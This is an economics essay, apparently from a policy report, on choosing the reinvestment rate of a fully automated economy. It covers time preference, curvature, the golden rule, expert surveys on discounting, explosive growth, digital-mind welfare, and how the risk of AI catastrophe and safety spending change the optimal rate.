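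In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans instead measured welfare per head and found that an optimal plan exists with no discounting, but not with any negative discount rate. He concluded that an ever-growing population leaves no way to give all individuals equal weight, and suggested that an open-ended future limits which ethical principles people can apply.

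In an automated economy, the cause is that the return on capital never falls. Population growth is less of a problem there, at least if η is well above 1. With η = 2, no discounting and a population growing by 1% a year, the example still has a best reinvestment rate, which rises from 50% to 55%. It still exists because consumption per person grows by 10% a year, so each person's shortfall from bliss shrinks by 10% a year while the number of people grows by only 1%.

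More generally, ρ = 0 causes no trouble as long as η is above 1. Wellbeing then has a ceiling, as Ramsey assumed, and each further postponement of consumption adds less. With η = 2, wellbeing is −1/C, which rises towards zero but never reaches it. In the example economy, the total shortfall from that ceiling over all time is 1/(4 × s × (1 − s)). This is 1.04 at a reinvestment rate of 40%, 1.00 at 50%, 1.56 at 80% and 25 at 99%. The best rate is 50%, as the formula predicts, and postponing consumption for too long now increases the shortfall.

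Another way out would be to plan for a limited period. Suppose a planner with ρ = 0 and η = 1 cares only about the next 50 years. The best plan is then to consume 2 units in the first year, a reinvestment rate of 90%, and let consumption grow by 20% a year. But the first-year rate becomes 95% if the period is 100 years and 99.5% if it is 1,000 years, so the rate depends on the period chosen. The plan also leaves no capital at the end. A planner who wants to leave some has to decide how much it is worth to the people who come afterwards, which means taking the later years into account again.

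Shiell's remedy for Koopmans's paradox is to rule out any plan in which consumption ever falls, since a splurge is always followed by a decline. That wouldn't help here, because consumption on the 99% and 99.9% paths rises every year. The problem with those paths is that consumption starts so low.

In 1965 Peter Diamond published a proof, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, about numerical scores for endless streams of wellbeing. If a score rises whenever some generation gains and none loses, and small changes in wellbeing make only small changes in the score, then the score can't treat all generations equally. This doesn't show that future people matter less, and a planner can still rank many plans by overtaking. Koopmans had produced the standard axioms for discounting five years earlier, but according to *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, he was uncomfortable with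 the result.

#### Curvature below 1

When η is below 1, wellbeing has no ceiling and extra consumption loses value only slowly. With η = 0.5, for example, quadrupling a person's consumption doubles their wellbeing. With η = 0.5 and ρ = 4%, the formula gives a reinvestment rate of 160% for the example economy, which is impossible.

If the economy keeps reinvesting everything, the consumption it could have later grows by 20% a year (r), and the wellbeing from that consumption grows by (1 − η) × r, or 10% a year. The planner discounts future wellbeing by only 4% a year (ρ), so it always prefers to wait another year before consuming, and no optimal plan exists. An optimal plan exists only if ρ is greater than (1 − η) × r.

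For ρ = 4%, this requires η to be above 0.2 if the return is 5% and above 0.8 if it is 20%. As returns rise, the lower limit on η approaches 1. Values of ρ and η that work in today's economy could therefore give no answer after automation. A planner who uses them in a computer model with a fixed end date may not notice, because the model will still produce a number.

#### Growth that explodes

The formula assumes a constant return. If the return rises as capital accumulates, growth speeds up, and in some models output becomes infinite at a definite date. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives this outcome from a model in which AI systems learn from the data that production creates. In the model, data never wears out, makes already automated tasks more productive and allows machines to take over more tasks. The outcome occurs even when tasks are strongly complementary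 and capital depreciates quickly.

Suppose the return in the example economy rises in proportion to the capital stock, so that it is 20% with 100 units of capital and 40% with 200. The reinvestment rate then determines when output becomes infinite, rather than a constant growth rate. This happens after 50 years if people reinvest 10%, after 12.5 years if they reinvest 40% and after 6.25 years if they reinvest 80%.

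Infinite output is impossible, but the model still has to rank plans to be useful. If η is 1 or less, every plan that reaches infinite output gives infinite total wellbeing, so the total can't distinguish a plan that takes 6 years to get there from one that takes 50. The planner then has to define "optimal" differently, perhaps by putting a physical ceiling on output. If η is above 1, Ramsey's original definition still works, because he allowed for a society that reaches bliss in a finite time. With η = 2 and no discounting, the best rate is still 50%, and output becomes infinite after ten years.

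Some people would want to prevent an explosion rather than choose when it happens. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a working paper, addresses a related question about research by AI systems. It studies what happens if society diverts a share of the automated workforce from improving AI to other uses, such as safety work or services for people. It proves that diverting a constant share, however large, only delays the explosion, but a rising share can prevent it. Under the paper's central estimates, turning the explosion into steady exponential growth requires diverting 47% of the automated workforce when AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

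The proof covers only the equation for AI capability, not the rest of the economy. It is still relevant to lawmakers because a law that permanently fixes one reinvestment rate is the constant-share case. If they think growth might explode and want to avoid that, the law would need to lower the rate as capability rises.

### The golden rule

Economists have another test for whether a country saves too much, and it doesn't involve ρ or η. In 1961 Edmund Phelps worked out which saving rate gives people the highest consumption they can sustain forever. He called it the golden rule because each generation would save as much as it would want earlier generations to have saved.

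In the economy with workers described in the first section, capital receives a third of income, so the golden rule is to invest a third of total output. If that economy were investing 40% and cut investment to a third, consumption would rise immediately and would still be about 1.4% higher in the long run. Every generation would gain, so no view about how to weigh generations against each other could justify staying at 40%. When investment is below a third, raising it helps later generations at the expense of the present one, so the choice depends on how their interests are weighed.

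A country can test for oversaving by comparing the net return on capital with the economy's growth rate. A return below the growth rate is a sign of waste. In this example, the economy grows 2% a year, and the return is about 0.8% at 40% investment and about 6.7% at 20% investment.

*The Savings Wedge* (Gaillard, Morrison and Wangner, 2026) applies the test to the United States and finds that the country saved about 10% too little before 2005 and about 6% too much afterwards. The paper then adjusts the test for risk and inequality. Income from capital is riskier than wages and more concentrated among the rich. Extra capital raises wages and lowers returns, so saving more helps poorer households. With these adjustments, the paper's preliminary estimates show that the country saved 30% too little before 2005 and hasn't saved too much since. This extra reason to save would disappear in an AK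 economy, where more capital changes neither wages nor returns.

The golden rule gives no guidance in an AK economy either. The return stays at 20% however much people save, while growth is s × 20%, so by this test people are saving too little at every reinvestment rate below 100%. Koopmans replaced Ramsey's bliss with golden-rule consumption as the target, but an AK economy has no highest sustainable level of consumption to aim for, because a higher reinvestment rate always leads to higher consumption eventually. Even the 99.5% path, on which people begin by consuming a tenth of a unit, passes the test, and only a rate of 100% fails it.

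## Choosing the discount rate and the worth of extra income

The formula for the best reinvestment rate depends on two numbers that no statistics office publishes: pure time preference (ρ) and curvature (η). Values that economists have defended give reinvestment rates from about 30% to 99.5% in the example economy, so accepting a rate means accepting a view on both numbers. Economists and philosophers have argued about them for a century, mostly when thinking about dams, nuclear waste or climate change, and some of their conclusions change when capital earns 20% a year.

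### Reasons to count later wellbeing equally

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments and blamed the habit on weak imagination. Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist of the same period, compared the habit to bad eyesight, because people see future pleasures as smaller than they are. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* explains that Pigou regarded impatience as a personal weakness that has no place in deciding what a society should do.

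The main argument for setting ρ at zero is that fairness allows a moral rule to treat people differently only for a morally relevant reason. Being richer is such a reason, but being born later doesn't seem to be one. *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (Arrow 1995) sets out this argument before rejecting its conclusion. An overview by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the economists Christian Gollier and James Hammitt likened discounting by date to racism and sexism.

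The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that there is no better case for counting an injury 1% less for each year before it happens than for each yard between the victim and the person who caused it. With the economist Tyler Cowen, he imagined a 21-year-old who is dying of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If ρ is 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time outweighs more than 400 million deaths today.

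Even a small rate has a large effect over a single lifetime. Wellbeing 50 years from now counts 78% as much as wellbeing today if ρ is 0.5%, 47% as much if ρ is 1.5%, and 14% as much if ρ is 4%, the higher of the two values used so far for the example economy.

Some people choose a small positive ρ only to account for the risk of extinction, not because they value later welfare less. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues found in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* that this was the most common reason experts gave for wanting a positive rate. One economist suggested about 0.2% a year. Such a figure is a forecast of risk rather than an ethical judgment, so it needs its own evidence (see "Adjusting for catastrophe, rivalry and limits to growth").

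### Reasons to count it for less

Rendall writes in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* that economists often argue that without discounting, people would have to invest nearly everything they have for the benefit of vast numbers of future people. Arrow illustrates this with a society that lives on a fixed supply of perishable goods. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up produces a tiny extra amount in every later year, forever. Without discounting, these gains add up to infinity, so however much the first generation has given up, it should give up more.

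Nobody faces exactly that choice, so Arrow also considered an economy like the automated one, where every generation can invest at a constant return. With ρ = 0, the best reinvestment rate is 1/η. He cited estimates that η is 1.5 or less, which makes the rate two thirds or more, and called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that ρ must be positive and tentatively suggested 1%.

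Raising ρ does little to lower the best reinvestment rate in an automated economy. With η = 1.5 and a return of 5%, raising ρ from zero to 1% lowers the best rate from 67% to 53%. With a return of 20%, it lowers the rate only to 63%. Lowering the rate to 40% at that return would take a ρ of 8%, at which wellbeing 50 years away counts for less than 2% as much as wellbeing now.

Parfit had a better answer to excessive sacrifice. He thought that people who object to it really believe that nobody can demand more than a certain sacrifice from any one generation, not that later wellbeing matters less. A limit on sacrifice directly reflects that belief, whereas discounting also makes it more acceptable to leave behind leaking nuclear waste that would have cost little to store properly.

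A limit on reinvestment also reduces later consumption surprisingly little when growth is fast. Suppose a planner with ρ = 4% and η = 1 would choose a reinvestment rate of 80%, but the law guarantees people at least 10 units of consumption a year. The economy then reinvests 50% at first. After about seven years it has 250 units of capital, and from then on the planner would choose more than 10 units of consumption anyway. People consume 2.5 times as much in the first year as they would have without the guarantee, and about 18% less from year 7 on.

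#### Special concern for one's own generation

Arrow's other argument is that people may give their own interests extra weight. A generation could give all later generations equal weight and itself more. Under ordinary discounting, by contrast, people 200 years away count for much less than people 100 years away. Arrow cites a survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney in which respondents gave those two groups almost equal weight.

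But each generation controls only its own saving, and has to guess what the next will do with the capital it inherits. In 1968 Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed this as a game between generations. Arrow points out that the resulting path of saving looks more or less like one a planner with a constant discount rate would choose, though no generation in the game uses a constant rate.

If η = 2 and the people who set the rate each year count that year's wellbeing twice as much as any later year's, the economy reinvests about 33% instead of 50%, as if ρ were nearly 7%. Each year's decision makers would like their successors to reinvest more than the successors will choose to. They would therefore all prefer a binding rule slightly above 33% to choosing again each year, which is an argument for putting the rate into law.

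Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, defends a positive rate as "discounting for kinship". Most people think parents may favour their own children over strangers, and on this view people alive now may favour their closer descendants over more distant ones. Parfit had objected that special concern can't justify inflicting grave harm on distant descendants or giving their interests a weight that shrinks towards nothing. Mogensen thinks such problems largely disappear for decisions that concern the whole world community.

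Even if this is right, it supports only a moderate rate. Halving people's weight with each 30-year generation is a strong preference for earlier generations, but it requires a ρ of only 2.3%. A ρ of 4% cuts their weight by 70% per generation.

Fast growth also makes the choice less of a trade-off between generations than it is in climate policy. The 80% path overtakes the 40% path in year 16, when most of the people who made the sacrifice will still be alive. One economist in the survey by Nesje and colleagues wanted to defer in part to individuals' own preferences. That seems reasonable when people are giving up some of their own present for their own future, but much less reasonable when they are giving up someone else's future.

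### Stern, Nordhaus and the evidence from behaviour

Another approach is to choose ρ and η to match how people behave. Climate economists call this the descriptive approach, and the alternative, which starts from ethics, the prescriptive approach. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) reviews both.

The best-known dispute between them began in 2006, when the British government published a review of climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern. He set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, and expected consumption to grow by 1.3% a year, so his social discount rate was 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. Nordhaus had used a ρ of 3% and an η of 1 in earlier models. By 2007 he used a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which gives a rate of 5.5% if growth is 2%.

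Preventing $100 trillion of climate damage 100 years from now is worth about $25 trillion today at Stern's discount rate, but less than $0.5 trillion at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, found that Stern's case for immediate, drastic emissions cuts depended decisively on combining a near-zero ρ with his choice of η. He also accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and imposing his own ethics on everyone else.

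ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two discount rates, though it got most of the attention. The rest comes from η and growth. In the example economy ρ matters even less. Stern's values give a reinvestment rate of 99.5%, and Nordhaus's give 46%. Replacing only Stern's ρ with Nordhaus's lowers the rate to 92.5%, while replacing only Stern's η lowers it to about 50%.

Supporters of the descriptive approach say that market interest rates show how people weigh the present against the future. They also argue that a government shouldn't put money into a project earning 2% if it could earn more elsewhere and leave later generations richer. But there are many market rates. Arrow notes that the US government required public projects to earn 10% from 1972 and 7% from 1992, because studies had found that corporations earned about that much. Short-term Treasury bills returned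 about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978.

The Cato Institute raises two further objections. Interest rates reflect how people plan their own lives, which may be a poor guide to what they owe their descendants. They also reflect mostly the preferences of people rich enough to save, and not at all those of people who aren't born yet.

A more basic problem is that the method is circular when used to set an economy's reinvestment rate. In the earlier example, owners and workers each save out of habit and together reinvest 26%. The economy grows at 5.2% a year with a return of 20%. If η is 2, the ρ that matches this behaviour is 20 − 2 × 5.2 = 9.6%. Putting 9.6% into the formula gives a best reinvestment rate of 26%, the rate the economy already had. The same would happen with any other starting rate. The descriptive approach can help to judge one dam against the rest of the economy's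 investments, but it can't show whether the economy as a whole invests too much.

Evidence from today's economy doesn't solve the problem either, because we can infer only the sum ρ + η × growth from an interest rate. With growth of 2%, Nordhaus's 5.5% fits a ρ of 3.5% and an η of 1 as well as it fits a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7. In the example economy, the first pair gives a reinvestment rate of 82.5% and the second gives 37%.

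### What η has to measure

One number in the formula describes how much a society dislikes inequality between rich and poor, including between richer and poorer generations. The same number also describes how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move their own consumption from one year to another. The table gives a test for each of the three, followed by the reinvestment rate for the example economy if ρ is 0.5%.

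| η | Inequality: loss to a person 100 times richer that is as bad as a 1% loss to a poor one | Risk: largest loss worth risking on a coin toss for a chance to double consumption | Timing: rise in consumption growth if the return rises by 5 points | Reinvestment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 5 points | 97.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 2.5 points | 48.8% |
| 3 | 93% | 24% | 1.7 points | 32.5% |

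Someone could reasonably choose different rows in different columns. A cautious person might refuse to risk more than a quarter of their income on the coin toss, which implies an η of about 3. The same person might think it absurd to take 93% of a rich person's income to spare a poor person a 1% loss, and so choose an η below 2 for inequality.

The inequality test comes from Dasgupta, who imagined one person living on $360 a year and another on $36,000. He agreed with Stern's near-zero ρ but thought an η of 1 gave too little weight to the poor, and argued for 2 to 3 or perhaps higher. He calculated that under Stern's values a country should save 97.5% of its output. Critics replied that he had left out technological progress. That reply is weaker in a fully automated economy, where reinvestment itself can sustain growth.

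The Cato Institute considers a hundredfold gap extreme, because world income per person has risen only about tenfold since 1870. At a tenfold gap, an η of 3 makes a 1% loss to the poor person as bad as a 43% loss to the rich one, which sounds less strange. But Dasgupta's case isn't extreme for somebody choosing a rate after full automation, because an economy growing at 16% a year produces a hundredfold gap in 29 years, and one growing at 8% does so in 58.

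Evidence about risk can lead to very different values of η. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022), in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, explain that the standard model with η = 2 predicts that shares should earn about 0.3 percentage points more than safe assets. In 16 countries between 1870 and 2015, shares earned 6.89% a year after inflation and government bills 0.98%. To explain that gap, the model needs an η of about 49. A planner who put 49 into the formula for the example economy would recommend reinvesting 2%.

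Hardly anyone thinks that η is 49. Economists have proposed other explanations for the gap, such as rare economic disasters. In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a formula that uses separate numbers for risk and timing, so a planner can treat people as very cautious about gambles without treating them as unwilling to wait. The formula for the reinvestment rate contains no risk, so its η is the one for timing and for inequality between generations. An AI adviser that takes its η from share prices or insurance purchases is using the number for risk instead.

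One philosopher in the survey of both professions used two values of η even for inequality: 0 where people wrongfully harm future generations, as with climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. The idea is that someone who damages a rich neighbour's house owes the full cost of repairs, even if the neighbour can easily afford them.

Estimates of η in the wider literature run from 0.5 to 4, with many around 2. If ρ is between 0 and 1% and η is between 1.5 and 3, the best reinvestment rate for the example economy is between 32% and 67%. That range is wide, but it excludes both the United States' present rate of 7% and the 99.5% implied by Stern's values.

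### Taking from people now for richer successors

The economist Thomas Schelling objected in 1995 that paying to slow climate change mostly transfers income from people living now to future people who will be better off. He called this "an unaccustomed direction for redistributing income", because governments normally try to help the poor.

His objection is stronger in an automated economy. Moving from the 40% path to the 80% path takes 8 of the 12 units from the people of year 0 to give the people of year 20 77.8 units instead of 55.9. On the 40% path with η = 2, a unit in year 0 is worth about 22 times as much as a unit in year 20. A unit invested in year 0 grows to about 38 units in 20 years, so reinvesting a little more would be worthwhile if ρ were zero. Moving all the way to 80% would not be worthwhile, because the people of year 0 would lose far more than the people of year 20 would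 gain.

One of several replies to Schelling is Ramsey's view that a growing population is a reason to save more, since more people will share whatever the present generation leaves. In the example economy, population growth of 1% a year adds only about 5 percentage points to the best reinvestment rate.

Ramsey also thought that new inventions could make saving either more or less urgent, because they create needs that people can meet better if they have saved beforehand, but also make production easier. New needs are a good reason to doubt a high η, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If medicine could add decades of healthy life at great expense, people 100 times richer than today might still value an extra unit of income highly.

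Some people can also be poor even when average income is high. The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Matthew Shahabian argue that people who suffer climate damage later may be poorer than the people paying to prevent it now, even if the world is richer on average. Similarly, automation could make the world richer on average but leave many people poor if few people own the machines. Giving people without a share of the machines one would help them, but raising the reinvestment rate wouldn't.

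The most convincing reply concerns durable public goods, such as a stable climate, the eradication of a disease, or scientific knowledge. Everyone can benefit from these at once, and a richer society may be unable to buy them back once they are lost. Revesz and Shahabian add that people may value a good environment more as they get richer, in which case discounting it for growth is a mistake. A cure that arrives ten years earlier also saves people who would otherwise have died before growth made them rich. This reply justifies particular investments but not doubling the number of chip factories, so a legislator should ask what the extra investment will buy before accepting this as a case for investing more overall.

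#### Rawls's just savings principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed a different way to decide. People should agree on how much each generation saves while imagining that they don't know which generation they belong to. Each generation should then save what it would want earlier generations to have saved for it. This resembles the golden rule that Phelps worked out ten years earlier, but Phelps was looking for the highest sustainable consumption, while Rawls wanted societies to save until they could securely support just institutions. He expected poor societies to save little and richer ones to save more until they reached that point.

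Rawls rejected pure time preference, but he thought that adding up wellbeing over time could demand too much of early, poor generations. He also couldn't apply his principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off. The first generation is usually the poorest, and later generations can't send anything back to it, so the principle would forbid saving.

Once a society has secured just institutions, Rawls's principle requires no further net saving. People may still save more, but they don't owe it to their successors. The example economy could then reinvest nothing and consume all 20 units every year. Anyone who thinks this is too little saving has to explain what later people would lack that justice requires, and on Rawls's view, missing the chance to be 100 times richer doesn't count.

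His principle is harder to apply during the transition to full automation. Institutions that depend on wages, income taxes and workers' ability to strike could weaken as output rises. The principle would then seem to require spending on whatever keeps them just, such as courts or a guaranteed income, before spending on faster growth.

### What experts recommend, and why 2% doesn't carry over

Governments often rely on expert opinion about discounting, and surveys suggest that experts largely agree. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) asked over 200 academics who had published on discounting to advise an international organisation about public projects with effects beyond 100 years. Their median social discount rate was 2% and the mean was 2.3%. More than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. In an earlier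 survey by Martin Weitzman, more than 2,000 economists gave answers from −3% to 27%.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, compared philosophers' answers with those of 197 economists to the same questions. They identified 46 philosophers with relevant publications. Of these, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any figures, and only 10 to 14 answered each numerical question. The philosophers' median discount rate was 2.4% and the economists' was 2.0%, while both means were 2.27%. All but one of the philosophers who gave a range accepted 2%.

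Philosophers and economists had different reasons. In the working-paper version, 64% of the philosophers and 25% of the economists set ρ at exactly zero. Philosophers also gave more weight to justice, as opposed to market returns, in choosing the rate (78.5% on average, against 61.5% for economists). Many philosophers were unwilling to reduce the question to a few numbers, which is probably why so few gave any.

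Gollier and colleagues surveyed a broad sample of professional economists. On average, the respondents would discount safe benefits ten years away at 2.30% and climate damages at 2.28%. Three quarters thought that governments should adjust the rate for a project's risk. For example, an intensive care unit is most useful in a pandemic, when the economy is doing badly, so it works like insurance and should have a lower rate than a railway that is busiest during a boom. The economists recommended a higher rate for railways than for hospitals, but the gap was much smaller than the gap between safe and risky investments in financial markets.

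A legislator can learn very little from the experts' agreement on a 2% discount rate if the economy is growing at 10% a year or more. The experts were advising on a world they expected to grow slowly. One economist described continued growth of 2% as "a very bright economic future", and one philosopher guessed between +2% and −2%. The social discount rate is ρ + η × growth, so people who choose different values of ρ and η can agree when growth is slow and disagree widely when it is fast.

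| | ρ | η | Discount rate at 2% growth | Discount rate at 10% growth | Reinvestment rate, example economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 99.5% |
| Economists' median values | 0.5% | 1 | 2.5% | 10.5% | 97.5% |
| Philosophers' median values | 0.075% | 1.25 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 80% |
| Arrow | 1% | 1.5 | 4% | 16% | 63% |
| Three of the philosophers | 0% | 2 | 4% | 20% | 50% |
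| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | 21.5% | 46% |

The economists' and philosophers' median values give the same discount rate when growth is 1.7%, close to what the world is used to, because the philosophers' lower ρ offsets their higher η. When Nesje and colleagues put both pairs of values into a climate model, the recommended policies were almost identical, with a cost of $219 per ton of carbon dioxide for the philosophers and $227 for the economists. In the example economy, however, people would consume about 4 units in the first year under the philosophers' values and half a unit under the economists'.

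These medians are only a rough guide to what the experts would say about automation. The philosophers' medians come from the ten who gave both numbers, and none of the ten held that combination. Only about a fifth of respondents in each profession recommended a discount rate equal to their own ρ + η × growth. Some of the others allowed for uncertainty about growth, and some rejected the framework. Economists whose numbers imply that people should live on half a unit would probably change their numbers.

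A government that kept the 2% rate during 10% growth would hold a stranger position than any in the table. If ρ is zero or more, η can be at most 0.2. An extra unit of consumption would then be worth at least 63% as much to a person ten times richer, which is hard to reconcile with taxing the rich more than the poor.

Averaging the experts' values wouldn't settle the matter either. "Giving the decision to voters, governments or trustees" covers how to combine the views of people who disagree.

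### Whose wellbeing counts

The formula adds up wellbeing but doesn't specify whose wellbeing to count. Nations usually give more weight to their own citizens than to foreigners, and one country might own most of the world's machines. If its planner counts only citizens, the example economy's 12 units of consumption all go to them. If the planner counts everybody and η is 2, a unit is worth 10,000 times as much to someone who consumes a hundredth of what a citizen does. The strongest alternative to reinvestment would then be aid to the poor abroad rather than more consumption at home.

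The choice of reinvestment rate raises the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. A large change in the rate would alter where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations different people would be born. Somebody born in year 60 on the 40% path can't complain that the 80% path would have been better for them, because on that path they would never have existed. Some philosophers conclude that the present generation owes future people less than it seems to. Parfit thought it makes no moral difference whether the worse-off and better-off people are the same individuals, and the formula also assumes this.

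AI systems might count too, if any of them can fare well or badly. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could multiply far faster than people and might gain much more wellbeing from the same resources. Nobody knows whether present systems have any wellbeing, but assuming they do would change the calculation more than most disputes about ρ.

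Suppose that η is 2, ρ is zero, and every mind counts equally. If the number of minds grows by 5% a year, the best reinvestment rate for the example economy is 75%. If it grows by 10% or more a year, there is no best rate. New minds then arrive at least as fast as growth improves each mind's life, so postponing consumption always looks better. The stock of AI chips has been growing faster than 10% a year.

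Counting the welfare of AI systems also blurs the line between consumption and investment. A data centre that runs a million digital minds is productive capital if they work for people, but it is also where they live. Computing power they use for their own benefit would be consumption, as housing is for people. A planner who counts only humans would record that computing as waste, while one who counts both would have to decide how much of it the minds deserve.

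## Adjusting for catastrophe, rivalry and limits to growth

The formula for the best reinvestment rate describes an economy that cannot be destroyed, has no rivals and never runs short of land or energy. Correcting for the risk of catastrophe usually lowers the rate, sometimes by half or more. Rivalry pushes countries towards a higher rate than they would choose if they could all agree. Physical limits lower the rate too, but probably by only a few percentage points until the economy is hundreds of times larger.

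### Danger that comes whatever people invest

Ramsey's model leaves out wars and earthquakes, and their effect on the best rate depends on what they destroy. If there is a 2% chance each year of an event that kills everyone, the planner should discount each later year by an extra 2%, because people may not be alive to enjoy it. With ρ = 4% and η = 2, the best rate for the example economy falls from 40% to 35%.

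Now suppose the 2% is the chance of a war that spares the people but destroys half the machines. The best rate rises to 45%, because people who may lose half their income want more in reserve. (If η is 1, the war leaves the rate unchanged.)

The yearly risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI is probably much smaller than 2%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) think that humanity would probably survive natural risks for at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that time by a factor of ten to a hundred. That implies a yearly risk below 0.1%, which lowers the best reinvestment rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

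### Danger that comes from growth

The correction is much larger if reinvestment itself creates the danger by producing more capable AI sooner. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) describes a simple case from his 2024 article, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People have to decide how large a risk to accept.

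A planner can decide how much extinction risk to accept by comparing expected wellbeing with and without AI. If the future is worth 100 with AI, barring extinction, and 90 without it, any risk below 10% is acceptable. The result depends heavily on η. When η is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling, so fast growth can make the future many times more valuable. When η is above 1, comfortable people are already near the ceiling, so growth can add little compared with what extinction would take away. Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, because people could then gain years of life as well as income.

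Growiec and Prettner calculated the acceptable risk for several values of η. They compared growth of 1.75% a year without advanced AI with growth of up to 40% after AI systems take over the main economic decisions. The middle column below shows their results for growth of 30% and a ρ of 3%.

| Curvature (η) | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction | The same, if a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption |
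|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

The figures in the middle column are tiny because of how good they assume life is now. They imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. When η is 2, that makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, so almost nothing could justify risking it. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Jones notes that this is 180 times yearly consumption, or about 4.5 years of consumption for each year a 40-year-old has left. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with that value.

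Higher curvature still means accepting less risk, but at η = 2 the acceptable risk is 10% rather than a thousandth of a percent. Anyone who quotes a near-zero limit on acceptable risk should say what value of life it assumes. The first row deserves even less trust, because total wellbeing with AI is infinite there and the planner would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction.

Caring more about future people can make a planner less cautious. With η = 1, cutting ρ from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 88%, because the fast growth that follows survival counts for more. If extinction is certain but comes later, a lower ρ makes the planner more cautious. With η = 1.5, a planner whose ρ is 3% accepts AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away, and one whose ρ is 1% requires at least 613 years.

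The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose η is 2, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, and building AI today carries a 10% risk. Waiting ten years is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 8%.

To work out how much to reinvest, suppose that each doubling of the example economy's capital brings some chance of extinction, and that the planner has to choose one constant rate. These are the best rates if ρ is 4% and a year of life is again worth 4.5 years of consumption.

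| Chance of extinction per doubling | Best rate, η = 1 | Best rate, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| 1% | 75% | 23% |
| 2% | 69% | 14% |

On the 40% path, a 1% chance of catastrophe per doubling adds up to about 11% over a century. If the danger were the same however much people invested, the best reinvestment rate would be 39.7% instead of 23%. For a planner with η = 2, whether reinvestment causes the danger therefore matters much more than how large the danger is. Jones points out that life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so it may be best to slow or even stop risky technology later.

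### Paying for safety

Slowing down isn't the only way to reduce danger. Jones's 2025 paper assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it safer. At the best level of spending,

safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the answer is 1.8%. Jones considers these values cautious.

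His full model gives a much higher figure. It assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best share averages above 8%, and most cases justify spending at least 1%, even if people care nothing about later generations. Spending nothing is best only if the risk is low and safety work is ineffective.

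In the example economy, 15.8% of output is about 3.2 units. The table shows where they could come from, counting safety spending as reinvestment.

| | Consumption | Safety | New capacity | Growth | Reinvestment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety spending | 12 | 0 | 8 | 8% | 40% |
| Safety paid for by slower growth | 12 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.8% | 40% |
| Safety paid for by consumption | 8.8 | 3.2 | 8 | 8% | 56% |
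| Slower growth, no safety spending | 15.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8% | 24% |

The first two plans have the same reinvestment rate but very different risks. A 24% legal cap on the rate would rule out both plans that pay for safety, so a legislator worried about catastrophe should set a minimum for safety spending separately from any limit on the total.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers an AI company that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from research on more capable models. In Gan's scenario, AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts within 18 months. Taking the computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and reduces the services customers receive by 11.5%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

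Whether taking computing power from customers or from research causes the smaller loss depends on whether the research computers can serve customers as soon as the 18 months are over. If they can, delaying the end means a large loss for customers, so it is better to take the computing power from customers now. Otherwise, slowing research causes the smaller loss. Slowing research also causes less loss when research already uses most of the computing power, as one leading company's 2026 accounts suggest it does. The risk figures are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the reasoning also applies to a country. The more a country already spends on expansion, the less it loses by funding safety out of growth.

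### Whether faster growth could be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give a reason to speed up growth instead. As Jones summarises it, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in great danger but too poor to spend enough on safety. If so, faster growth may be best because it would get humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

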